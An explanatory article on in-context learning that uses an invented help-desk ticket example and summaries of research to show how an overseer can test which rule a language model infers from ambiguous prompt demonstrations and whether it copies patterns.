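# Predicting what a language model will do from a few examples in its prompt

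## What in-context learning is and what an overseer has to predict

In-context learning is a language model's ability to take up a task from material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The prompt is the text the model receives before it writes anything, and the weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. The material is often a handful of worked examples, but it can be almost any text. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the everyday example of a model that writes a new file for a software project and matches the style and content of the files already in its prompt.

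An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for what a model does, therefore has to study both the trained model and the text in its prompt.

### How a prompt becomes a task

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software then picks a token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of several tokens is a chain of such steps, and its probability is the product of theirs:

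P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Here is a short prompt in full:

```
hot -> cold
early -> late
heavy -> light
empty ->
```

None of the four lines states a task, yet a capable model will very probably write "full". Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, a worked example that pairs an input with its output. The unfinished line is the query, the new input that the model must answer. A prompt with n demonstrations is called "n-shot", so this one is 3-shot. The "task" is, for the model, only the most plausible way to continue the text. If the software lets it keep writing, it may well add a fifth line with a new pair, because lists of opposites tend to continue.

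An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab lists what a model has to work out from such a prompt: the kind of inputs to expect, the kind of outputs, how inputs map to outputs, and the format. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token in ordinary documents, not for this task specifically. But the parts of a document are related (the rows of a table share a layout, the paragraphs of an article share a subject), so a model that predicts documents well must infer from the first lines what sort of text it is in. The explainer treats this as a form of Bayesian inference, which is one of several theories of what happens inside the model.

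Fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a task, is further training that changes the model's weights, so its effects persist in every later use of that copy. Demonstrations affect the model only while they are in the prompt. They work on both base models, which have learned only to predict text, and post-trained models, which are base models trained further to act as assistants. Post-trained models also have habits such as following instructions and declining some requests, so a forecast that holds for one kind of model may fail for the other.

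### From GPT-3 to video models

In-context learning became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) credited earlier work on GPT-2 with the idea and tested it far more systematically. They gave GPT-3 an instruction alone (zero-shot), one demonstration (one-shot), or as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). They wrote that fine-tuning usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

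On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, its scores were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0. More than half of each gain came with the first demonstration. A solved quiz question doesn't contain the answer to a different one, so the TriviaQA demonstrations must have helped GPT-3 use knowledge already stored in its weights. GPT-3 also showed some skill at tasks that required more adaptation, such as unscrambling words or using a made-up word after a single definition. It struggled on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

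Brown and colleagues also trained smaller models, from 125 million weights up, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size. They left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. If it only recognises old tasks, an overseer should find it easier to predict, because the set of tasks it can do is in principle fixed.

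By late 2026 researchers had shown in-context learning in models that generate video. *Video In-Context Learning*, presented in 2025, trained models on video until they could imitate a demonstration clip in a new scene. *Unifying Video Tasks via Spatiotemporal Analogy* (2026) arranges a clip, its altered version and a new clip in one grid, and its model, VIGEO, fills in the missing panel, which should show the same change made to the new clip. VIGEO did this on 7 of 12 kinds of task that its training had left out. Google DeepMind's *Video models are in-context learners* used two existing models, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, without training them further. Across many of the tasks tested, errors fell steadily as the number of examples rose.

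Models that interpret video have done less well. *VideoNet* (2026) tested them on recognising specialised actions, with and without example clips, and found that the clips helped them only a little, by amounts that varied widely between models, while people improved much more. In the easier version of the test, GPT-5.4 reached 81.0% with three example clips and people reached 93.5%. A model may therefore make little use of the demonstrations in its prompt, so an overseer also has to check how much it uses them.

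### Six tickets and many rules

Take an invented case. A company wants a model to sort messages to its help desk, and an employee writes this prompt:

```
You took my payment twice and nobody answers. Fix this now! -> URGENT
How do I change the language of the menu? -> ROUTINE
Third failed payment this week. This is a disgrace! -> URGENT
My payment has vanished and your help page is useless! -> URGENT
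Please send me the manual for the new scanner. -> ROUTINE
The update works, thank you. Can I turn off the sounds? -> ROUTINE
```

Every urgent ticket mentions a payment and sounds angry, and no routine ticket does either. The employee may have had only payments in mind and never noticed the anger. Now a customer writes: "Hello, my last payment may have gone through twice. Could you have a look when you have time?" This ticket is urgent if urgency depends on payments, but routine if it depends on anger.

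A candidate rule is one that fits every demonstration, and here there are at least four. A diagnostic query is one on which candidate rules give different answers, such as the polite message about a payment or an angry message about a crash.

| Candidate rule: a ticket is urgent if it... | Polite ticket about a payment | Angry ticket about a crash |
|---|---|---|
| mentions a payment | URGENT | ROUTINE |
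| sounds angry | ROUTINE | URGENT |
| does both | ROUTINE | ROUTINE |
| does either | URGENT | URGENT |

Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of ticket, and the six demonstrations cover only two of them. Each of the other two can take either label, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the demonstrations. With k features that always occur together in the demonstrations, there are 2^k kinds of ticket. The demonstrations still show the labels of only two, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit. The employee's urgent tickets also all end in an exclamation mark, which makes three features and 64 rules, most of them too odd for a person to consider.

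Sixty more tickets of the same sort would not exclude any of the four rules in the table, but one labeled demonstration of a polite payment ticket would leave only two. Until the prompt includes such a demonstration, the model's behavior depends on its prior, which is how strongly it leans towards each rule before it sees any demonstrations.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) measured how such ambiguity affects accuracy, using two pools of ten labelled pairs. Several plausible rules could explain the pairs in one pool, while the pairs in the other pointed much more firmly to a single rule. In both tasks tested, prompts with two, four or eight demonstrations from the ambiguous pool gave consistently lower accuracy on new queries, and the gap generally widened as demonstrations were added. The arithmetic would lead one to expect this, since more examples help most when they rule out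 candidate rules. The accuracy score does not distinguish a model that faithfully applied the wrong candidate rule from one that applied no rule at all.

### What there is to predict

The question "How will the model behave?" is too vague to forecast. An overseer may want to predict the model's answer to a single query, such as whether it will label a polite customer's message URGENT. Because the software may choose tokens at random, even complete knowledge of the model might give only a probability.

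More often the overseer cares about the error rate over many queries like the demonstrations, which can be easy to predict even when the rule is unknown. Suppose the company wants payment problems first, and payment problems and anger are both present or both absent in 95 of every 100 tickets. All four rules agree on those 95. A model that follows any of the four will be wrong on at most 5% of tickets, so a test on ordinary tickets will look reassuring whichever rule it follows.

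Behaviour on queries unlike the demonstrations is harder to predict. Suppose the model and prompt stay the same, but a billing fault produces a wave of polite messages, so that 40 tickets in 100 mention a payment without anger and the rest show both features or neither. A model that follows payments now makes no errors, while one that follows anger gets 40% wrong. Queries may also differ more than this, such as a ticket in another language or a message that contains instructions to the model, and then the candidate rules may give no clear answer.

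The demonstrations can also have side effects on tone, format or conduct. In all six, the model replies with one word in capitals and never asks for more information. If the same prompt later asks for a draft reply to a customer, the draft may pick up some of that curtness, or some of the customers' anger. An overseer who counts only correct labels would miss these effects.

For any of these targets, a good prediction is one that the forecaster writes down beforehand, with a probability, and then scores. An example is "With this prompt and this version of the model, at least 80 of 100 polite payment tickets will come back URGENT; probability 0.7." "The model will probably focus on payments" is too vague, because almost any result could be made to fit it. The forecaster has to write the prediction down beforehand because four rules fit the demonstrations, and once the answers are in, someone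 can always pick the one that explains them. Including a probability lets the forecaster use a scoring rule, a formula that grades forecasts against outcomes, to tell well-founded confidence from luck over a series of forecasts.

### Why this matters for safety

Developers test a model before release, mostly with their own prompts. After release, whoever writes the prompt sets part of the model's behaviour, and in the ticket case that is an employee of the customer. If angry people end up at the front of the queue, no test of the bare model (the model without the six demonstrations) would have found this, because the behaviour did not exist until the employee supplied the demonstrations. When a model processes files or messages from outside, strangers also write part of its prompt, and some may mean harm.

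Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) put this problem first in a list of 18 in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. They argued that in-context learning is a black box, because no one had a robust account of how it arises in training or what mechanism carries it out, and existing theories explained only parts of it. Developers use it to steer models and build agents, and attackers use it for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Without a robust account, it is hard to foresee how a prompt will change a model's behaviour in use, including whether it will unlock a dangerous capability.

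Anwar and colleagues also asked what behaviours a prompt can produce at all. If some prompt exists for every behaviour, jailbreaks may be impossible to rule out. They discussed a theoretical result that suggests this is possible, in which a fairly small model can, with the right prompt, approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. But they cautioned that the proof needs hand-crafted weights and unrealistically long prompts, and that ordinary training may never produce such a model.

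That was the state of the problem in September 2024. The argument applies when prediction requires understanding the mechanism, and often it does not. Someone who runs the ticket prompt on a few hundred ordinary tickets can forecast the error rate on the next few hundred quite well without knowing what happens inside the model. Not understanding the mechanism matters most when past tests are a poor guide, which is the case for queries unlike the tested ones and prompts nobody has tried. Those are also the cases that worry people about safety.

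The overseer first checks which rule the model learns from ambiguous examples, and whether it has learned a rule at all or is copying a surface pattern. Next, the overseer tests examples that contradict the model's prior knowledge, its instructions or each other. The overseer then measures how much the order, wording and choice of examples matter, and how behaviour changes as more are added. After that, the overseer looks for side effects in generated text and signs of a rule in the model's internal activity. Finally, the overseer records the forecast, scores it and decides how many cases to test.

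## Finding which rule the model takes from ambiguous examples

Before a company relies on the ticket prompt, it needs to know how the model will label a ticket from a polite customer who paid twice. The six demonstrations don't determine that label, so the employee has to run such tickets through the model and check the results.

### Testing the ticket prompt

The first step is to list the four candidate rules: payment, anger, both or either. The list should also include features that nobody intended, such as the exclamation marks, because the test can only detect rules that are on the list.

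For the diagnostic queries, the employee writes 40 calm tickets about a payment and 40 angry tickets about anything else, which are enough to separate the four main rules. Half of each kind end with an exclamation mark, so that punctuation does not vary with anger. The employee gives the model each ticket separately, after the same six demonstrations. A model following the payment rule would answer URGENT to all 40 calm payment tickets and none of the angry ones. The anger rule would give 0 and 40, "both" would give 0 and 0, and "either" would give 40 and 40. If the model answers URGENT to 34 of the calm payment tickets and 6 of the angry ones, its answers are closest to the payment rule.

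Another 40 calm tickets would probably not give 34 again. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of queries and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 34 out of 40 it runs from about 71% to 93%, and for 6 out of 40 from about 7% to 29%. Both are well clear of 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for the lean towards payments. If the employee had tried only ten calm tickets and nine had come back URGENT, the interval would run from 60% to 98%, which is too wide to say whether the model nearly always uses payments or does so only a little more often than not.

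The interval accounts only for chance variation in which tickets the employee wrote. It assumes that those tickets resemble what customers will send, and forty rewordings of one complaint provide far less evidence than forty separate tests. It also doesn't account for how the results might change with a different set of six demonstrations.

The twelve exceptions are also worth checking. If the six calm tickets that came back ROUTINE all mention an "invoice" and never a "payment", the model may be using a narrower rule, which can be tested in another round. If the exceptions have nothing in common, the model may be weighing payment and anger together, or it may follow no rule and copy the label of the most similar demonstration. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) examines this last possibility with different tests.

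Two controls make the result easier to interpret. Some ordinary tickets, with both features or neither, show whether the model can do the task at all. The employee should also run the 80 diagnostic tickets with no demonstrations, only a request to answer URGENT or ROUTINE. Because those words already have meanings, a model might call payment problems urgent without any examples. If it does, the preference comes mostly from the model's prior, and the demonstrations had little effect.

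The company can use the measured preference to forecast errors. During the billing fault, 40 of every 100 tickets are calm ones about payments, and the company can expect the model to mislabel about 15% of those. That is 6 errors per 100 tickets, with a range of about 3 to 12.

### Which features win

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) sets out this method for in-context learning, adapting an approach that Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues had used on other learning systems. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight for each label, in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The labels were bare digits, so they gave no hint about which feature to use. The researchers then tested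 1,200 queries for which the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and averaged the results over three random sets of demonstrations.

Their measure for a feature h is the h-accuracy, the share of diagnostic queries on which the model gives the label that h would give. With two labels, an answer that disagrees with one feature must agree with the other, so the two accuracies add up to 100%, and 50% means the model favors neither feature. In the ticket test the payment-accuracy is (34 + 34)/80, or 85%. This single figure can mislead when the candidate rules include compound ones. A model that followed "either" would answer URGENT all 80 times and score 50%, the same as random guessing would on average, so it helps to report the two counts separately.

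Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. When the examples could be explained by either a review's sentiment or its final punctuation mark, a feature much like the employee's exclamation marks, davinci followed sentiment on 98.3% of diagnostic queries and text-davinci-002 on 99.1%. When the two possible features were sentiment and the source of the review (film or restaurant), davinci followed sentiment on 56.1%, close to an even split, and text-davinci-002 on 92.4%.

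The two models differed more on pairs of sentences. The intended task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, and the rival feature was the genre of the text. Davinci followed genre on 88.5% of the diagnostic queries, while text-davinci-002 followed implication on 65.9%. The researchers suggested that the instruction training might have included similar tasks. On toxic comments, neither model had a clear overall preference. Both models are several generations old, so these figures don't predict how a current model will behave, but they show that a preference measured on a base model may not hold after post-training.

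### Whether the simplest rule wins

Predicting which rule the model will take would save an overseer the work of measuring its preference. The obvious guess is that it takes the simplest rule that fits the demonstrations, and a Bayesian argument supports this. Suppose a simple family contains 4 possible rules and a complex one 256, both families are equally likely at the start, and exactly one rule in each fits the demonstrations. A rule picked at random from the simple family fits with probability 1/4, and one from the complex family with probability 1/256, so after the demonstrations the simple family is 64 times as likely as the complex one.

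*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva et al., 2025) found that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use the simpler rule when two rules fit. The networks were trained on sequences in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol alone or on the last three. A three-symbol rule can reproduce anything a one-symbol rule produces, but on the simpler sequences the trained networks used only the last symbol. GPT-4 was also given strings of bits whose labels matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits, and it consistently followed the first bit. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, 2024) found that models learn an unfamiliar concept from examples more successfully when its logical formula is short, although this concerns how hard a rule is to learn rather than which of two fitting rules a model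 picks.

Models do worse when they have to state the hypothesis themselves. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models facts about invented creatures arranged in a tree of types, hid some of the facts, and asked for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. In an illustration with real animals, "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together explain the observations, but "all rodents are mammals" explains them with a single hypothesis. Sun and Saparov counted an answer as weakly correct if it explained every observation and as strongly correct only if it matched the simplest explanation.

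With one hidden fact and a tree one level deep, all the models scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. With several hidden facts, accuracy for most models fell below 50% once the tree had two levels. GPT-5.4 and o3 often had near-perfect weak accuracy on shallow trees, but their strong accuracy was lower and fell faster as the trees grew. Some models merely restated the observations or reversed the direction of a rule ("all mammals are cats"). Eight worked examples with trees as deep as the question's raised strong accuracy on the deeper trees, but eight examples with the simplest trees made little difference.

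So it is reasonable to predict that the model will follow the simpler rule when there are two short candidates and it only has to produce a label. What counts as simple also depends on the concepts a model already has. A programmer would find "ends in an exclamation mark" a very simple rule, but both GPT-3 models almost always followed sentiment instead. In the ticket case, simplicity makes "both" and "either" less likely but doesn't help choose between payments and anger.

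### When the answers are numbers

Suppose the employee wants the model to predict how many minutes each ticket will take. The candidate rules are then curves, and infinitely many curves pass through any small set of points. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to measure which curves a model tends to follow.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. One draw from it gives a whole curve, and the heights of the curve at any chosen inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the heights at two inputs correlate, given the distance d between them. The researchers drew functions from two kernels:

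- rough (Matérn ½): exp(−d/ℓ)
- smooth (squared exponential): exp(−d²/2ℓ)

The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be while their heights stay strongly correlated. When ℓ is 1, two inputs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.90 under the rough kernel and 0.995 under the smooth one, so rough curves jitter at every scale while smooth ones bend gently. Given some points on a curve, a Gaussian process also predicts the height at a new input as a normal distribution. If its kernel is the one that generated the curve, no other method predicts better on average.

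Akata and colleagues drew 200 functions for each kernel at length scales of 1 and 8 and added noise. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights up to 49 demonstrations from a function and asked for the output at a new input. They then plotted the average error against the number of demonstrations and compared this learning curve with two baselines. The lower baseline was the error of a Gaussian process with the right kernel, and the upper one was the expected error from repeating the output of the nearest input seen so far.

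The models' errors were generally well below the upper baseline and approached the lower one as demonstrations accumulated, so the models did more than repeat the nearest example. The smallest model made larger errors than the other two, which did not differ significantly. Not every model family could do the task, and it makes little sense to ask which curves a model prefers if it cannot fit any. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion weights sometimes beat the nearest-example method, and the Mistral models did very poorly.

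To measure the preference, the researchers calculated how probable the models' answers were under Gaussian processes with different kernels, given the same demonstrations. For functions of one input, all three models' answers were most probable under the rough kernel and least probable under the smooth one, even when the demonstrations came from smooth curves. This was surprising because people tend to expect smooth functions.

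But the method has a flaw that the researchers found themselves. If an answer misses a kernel's predicted mean by r, and the prediction has variance v, the answer's score is

−½ × [log(2πv) + r²/v]

A vague prediction loses less from a large miss. A miss of 3 scores −5.4 when the predicted variance is 1 and −2.7 when it is 4. Rough kernels make vaguer predictions because a jagged curve could be almost anywhere between two known points. To see how much this mattered, Akata and colleagues replaced the language model with Gaussian processes whose kernels they knew. The method could not reliably recover those kernels. Even the predictions of a smooth process on smooth functions scored much better under the rough kernel. The language model's apparent preference for rough functions would therefore have shown up even in a predictor that preferred smooth ones.

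To correct for this, they added the same extra variance to every kernel's predictions, estimating its size from all the answers together, which reduces the advantage of making vague predictions. The models' answers then became more probable under smoother kernels, though this depended partly on which functions the demonstrations came from. Among smooth kernels, those with short length scales still fitted best, as in the original finding, which suggests that the models tend to predict outputs that change over short distances. For functions of three or four inputs, the smooth kernel had scored best even before the correction, but those scores also depend on how vague each kernel's predictions are. The paper's abstract reports the preference for rough functions without this qualification, so the supplement is worth reading before citing it.

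The employee can run the same check by replacing the model with four short programs, each of which applies one candidate rule to tickets with known features. If the scoring does not identify the right rule for each program, the queries or the scoring are at fault. The model's test result holds only for the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) that the employee tested. When Akata and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model further on smooth functions, its answers moved towards smoother kernels.

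### How far the rule carries

A calm ticket about a payment differs from the demonstrations in one respect. Real tickets will differ in more ways, and a model that follows a rule on short English messages may not follow it on a long message with three complaints.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, studied this with nine tasks that have exact rules and use mostly artificial symbols, so that a model has to rely on its demonstrations. One task is to say whether a string contains the sequence abcabb, and another is to say whether a list of moves leads through a maze. The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B. Some queries came from the same distribution as the demonstrations and others from four increasingly distant ones, with larger mazes, for example.

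Accuracy generally fell as the queries became less like the demonstrations. It fell about three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, as with demonstrations alone. Yet chain-of-thought prompts gave the best results in four of the nine tasks. The most accurate prompt on ordinary queries can therefore lose accuracy fastest on unusual ones.

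Success on one task is also a poor predictor of success on a similar one. Computer scientists put the string task and the maze task in the same class, because a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve either. With the best prompt for each, the models averaged 94% on the strings and 63% on the maze. De Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the task could score at most 95%. The models usually needed 50 to 100 demonstrations to reach even these averages.

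The models tested are old, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. He predicted that they would do better but remain uneven. Sorting tickets also draws on knowledge about language that artificial symbols remove. The employee can therefore reuse the design of the test, but not its accuracy figures. Diagnostic tickets can be grouped by how much they differ from the demonstrations, such as short English messages, long messages and messages in Spanish, with each group counted separately. The result of 34 out of 40 applies only to the short English messages.

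A model can also follow a rule from its examples even when the rule leads to false answers. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed six frontier models demonstrations of a false rule, then asked them factual questions. Five of the six gave the false rule's answer more often than the true one.

### Adding an example or stating the rule

If the test had instead shown that the model followed anger, the employee could have stated the intended rule in words or added an identifying example, which fits the intended rule and contradicts a rival rule.

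*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* uses cities to explain why it helps to include examples that identify the rule. "Japan -> Tokyo" and "France -> Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", but "Australia -> Sydney" and "Turkey -> Istanbul" rule out "name the capital". The paper compares pools of ambiguous and identifying examples on two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion weights. One task was to name the sport associated with a country, and the other was to name a person associated with a company, such as its founder. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent, first with ambiguous examples and then with identifying ones.

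| Task and model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, 30 billion | 12.2 / 17.6 | 15.1 / 41.0 | 16.4 / 55.9 |
| Sport, 235 billion | 26.5 / 42.1 | 26.7 / 54.2 | 20.2 / 60.2 |
| Person, 30 billion | 73.5 / 90.8 | 77.5 / 95.0 | 82.0 / 99.0 |
| Person, 235 billion | 71.3 / 94.0 | 70.8 / 93.1 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

The gap widened only on the sport task, where extra ambiguous examples had almost no effect. On the person task it stayed near 20 points, and the larger model did worse with eight identifying examples than with two. The two pools contained different pairs, so something other than ambiguity may have contributed to the gap.

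A second experiment in the same paper removes that doubt. Small transformers had to work out whether a prompt showed addition, subtraction or multiplication, with each result taken as the remainder after division by 17. The inputs 0 and 0 give 0 under all three operations, so that example adds no evidence however often it appears. An identifying example, whose inputs give a different result under each operation, adds an average of 5.4 to the log odds of addition over either of the other two operations. With eight demonstrations, the average error was 0.45 when about a quarter of them were identifying and 0.06 when all were.

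Si and colleagues compared four ways to steer the two GPT-3 models away from sentiment: making half of the 16 demonstrations identifying, adding an instruction, replacing the digit labels with meaningful ones such as "movie" and "other", and adding a one-line explanation to each demonstration. The table gives the percentage of diagnostic queries on which the model then used the intended feature.

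| Change to the prompt | Source of review: davinci | Source of review: text-davinci-002 | Final punctuation: davinci | Final punctuation: text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Identifying examples | 99.7 | 99.3 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| Instruction | 22.4 | 98.9 | 2.0 | about 15 |
| Meaningful labels | 99.0 | 99.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Explanations | 74.2 | 73.6 | 31.4 | 49.5 |

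When the intended feature was the source of the review, the instruction worked as well as eight identifying examples for the post-trained model, text-davinci-002, but had the opposite of the intended effect on the base model, davinci. When the intended feature was punctuation, no method worked reliably, although explanations got text-davinci-002 to use it about half the time. Averaged over all the tasks and competing features, the instruction shifted text-davinci-002 toward the intended feature by 24 points and the identifying examples shifted it by 21. For davinci, the instruction produced a shift of −2 points and the examples a shift of 19.

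With a post-trained model, the employee would do well to start by stating the rule in a sentence, because that can settle many cases at once. A calm payment ticket labelled URGENT rules out "anger" and "both" but not "either", so the employee also needs an angry crash ticket labelled ROUTINE. With punctuation as a third feature, covering every kind of ticket would take either six more examples or one instruction: "A ticket is urgent if the customer has a problem with a payment, whatever its tone or punctuation."

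The sentence still leaves unclear what counts as "a problem with a payment". A customer who asks how long refunds take may or may not have one, and a labelled example settles that better than a longer definition. The examples must agree with the sentence, because otherwise it is unclear which one the model will follow. The employee then writes 80 new diagnostic tickets, because some of the old ones may closely resemble the added examples, and reruns the test.

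## Telling a learned rule from a copied pattern

Suppose that in the rerun the model labels 38 of 40 calm payment tickets URGENT. The revised prompt contains a calm payment ticket marked URGENT, so the model may be applying the payment rule. But it may also be finding the demonstration most like each new ticket and copying its label. Both methods give the same answers on these 40 tickets, so the score doesn't show which one the model is using. They could give different answers on other tickets, such as an urgent ticket worded like one of the routine demonstrations.

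Bayes' rule shows how much an answer can reveal:

odds of rule against copying, after the answer = odds before × P(answer | rule) / P(answer | copying)

A useful test needs queries on which learning the rule and copying would probably produce different labels. If a model that learned the rule would label a ticket correctly 90% of the time and one that copies would do so only 10% of the time, a single correct answer multiplies the odds that the model learned the rule rather than copied by nine. If both would be correct 95% of the time, even a thousand correct answers don't change the odds.

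*ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and robots, uses the same principle. Each task has three versions of its rule, which require different behaviour in the same situation, so an agent that acts from a fixed habit can satisfy at most one.

### The wug test

*From Copying to Composition* separates copying from rule-following with made-up words. Each prompt gives endings for four features, such as -il for "small", -or for "big", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". Some lines show one ending at a time, as in "big trum = trum-or", and others combine two. The prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the last:

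| | one (-um) | many (-nak) |
|---|---|---|
| **small (-il)** | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| **big (-or)** | zud-or-um | wug-? |

A model that combines the two endings writes "wug-or-nak", while one that reuses the endings of the closest example, the other "big" word, writes "wug-or-um". Each test prompt has 14 lines in shuffled order and uses new words and endings, so a model can't succeed by remembering a fixed pairing.

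The main measure compares the probabilities of the two words:

P(copy) = P(wug-or-um) / (P(wug-or-um) + P(wug-or-nak))

If the model gives the copied word a probability of 6% and the right word 2%, P(copy) is 0.75. P(copy) compares only these two words, so a low value doesn't prove that the model can produce the right word. The researchers also counted how often the right word ranked first among the four possible combinations, where chance is 25%, and how often the model wrote it without being given any options.

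They tested 17 models. Six mostly copied, with a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight mostly applied the rule, with at most 0.30, and three fell between. Here are six of the 17:

| Model | P(copy) | Right word ranked first | Right word written without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
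| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Size doesn't explain the grouping. Pythia-12B copies and Qwen3-1.7B doesn't, even though Pythia-12B has about seven times as many weights. The larger Qwen3 models did copy less, so size may help when the training is similar. The length of training may matter too, since Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion tokens, but OLMoE-1B-7B still preferred the copied word after 5 trillion.

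The researchers tested which words in the prompt an answer depended on by blocking the model from reading chosen words when it answered. Their score was the natural logarithm of the right word's probability minus the natural logarithm of the copied word's, so it was positive when the right word was likelier. Blocking the ending of the closest example raised Pythia-2.8B's score from −2.1 to +2.6. Blocking the word "many" in the query lowered Qwen3-8B's score from +8.9 to −1.5, so Qwen had depended more on the query, whereas Pythia had depended more on the example.

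Blocking requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can delete lines from a prompt. Deleting the closest example raised the score by 3.3 for Pythia-2.8B, enough to reverse its preference, but lowered it by only 0.2 for Qwen3-8B. Deleting unrelated lines had little effect on either model's score.

Models can fall between copying a pattern and following a rule. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that Pythia models could continue patterns made of random tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorised. The models did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, although an exact procedure for manipulating symbols would not depend on how common the symbols are.

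### What the model learns first

*From Copying to Composition* also followed models through training, using their checkpoints. In OLMo-2-7B, the parts of the skill appeared long before the model could combine them:

| Ability on the made-up-word task | Training tokens at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word before adding an ending | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first feature | 76 billion |
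| Writes combinations that the prompt has shown | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second feature | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the query than on the closest example | 336 to 630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination without options at least 15% of the time | 3.6 trillion |

Accuracy was still at or below chance at 630 billion tokens, so it did not show that the query had begun to matter more than the closest example. An overseer who tracks only correct answers would see no progress and then a seemingly sudden rise. P(copy) gives an earlier warning, since the two candidate words had become about equally likely by 630 billion tokens.

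This order is common but not universal. In an older OLMo model, the query and the example had about equal influence until well after accuracy had started to rise. When short codes replaced the word endings, OLMo-2-7B began to beat chance after about 143 billion training tokens, around when the query became more influential than the example.

The researchers then trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a model that mostly copied, on another billion tokens. With ordinary text, it still wrote the missing word only 1.3% of the time. Adding natural passages that define a term and later use it didn't help. But when 3% of the text consisted of synthetic documents that defined endings and then asked for words built from them, the model wrote the missing word 99.4% of the time, and P(copy) fell below 0.01. In the smaller SmolLM2-360M, such documents worked even when they asked only for combinations they had already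 shown. The model apparently needed practice looking up temporary definitions, not practice with missing combinations.

To suppress copying, the researchers trained SmolLM2-360M so that ten attention heads, which move information from earlier text to later text, almost stopped reading the closest example's ending. The model still never wrote the missing word.

The new skill also stayed narrow. After the same kind of synthetic training, five models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 91% and 100% on the missing word, but didn't reliably improve on other tests of combining rules. In a separate experiment, researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B on definitions of labels or terms followed by questions about them. Its accuracy with made-up labels rose by more than 17 percentage points on two datasets outside its training, but its score on the wug test didn't change. If a developer reports that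 a model now follows rules from its prompt, the overseer should ask which kinds of prompt the model was trained on.

The study covers base models with at most 13 billion parameters and mostly one kind of task. It shows that a model can have every part of a skill and still copy a pattern, but its percentages don't apply to a current assistant.

### From 81% to 0% and back

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that a model that has learned to follow a rule does not always keep following it as training continues, contrary to what the table of training stages might suggest. They tested checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, with up to 70 billion weights.

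In their repeated-answer test, every demonstration has the same correct answer and the query has a different one. For example, the prompt might contain several algebra problems whose answer is 83, followed by one whose answer is 16. An earlier study, *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), found a related effect in multiple-choice questions: the more demonstrations had D as the answer, the more likely the model was to answer D.

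In the successive-answer test, the correct answers to the demonstrations go up by one each time. A short version has three arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by "68 − 60". A model that does the subtraction answers 8, while one that continues the sequence answers 4. The actual test used 32 demonstrations, so continuing the sequence would give 33.

"Count upwards" is also a candidate rule, but it is a shortcut because it ignores the question. The test therefore measures whether the model links each answer to its own question or only to the answers before it.

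The flipped-answer test uses film reviews and other texts with their labels swapped, so that praise is marked "Negative". A model that follows these demonstrations also marks new praise "Negative". If it answers "Positive", it has failed the test because it relied on what it learned in training, not because it copied from the prompt.

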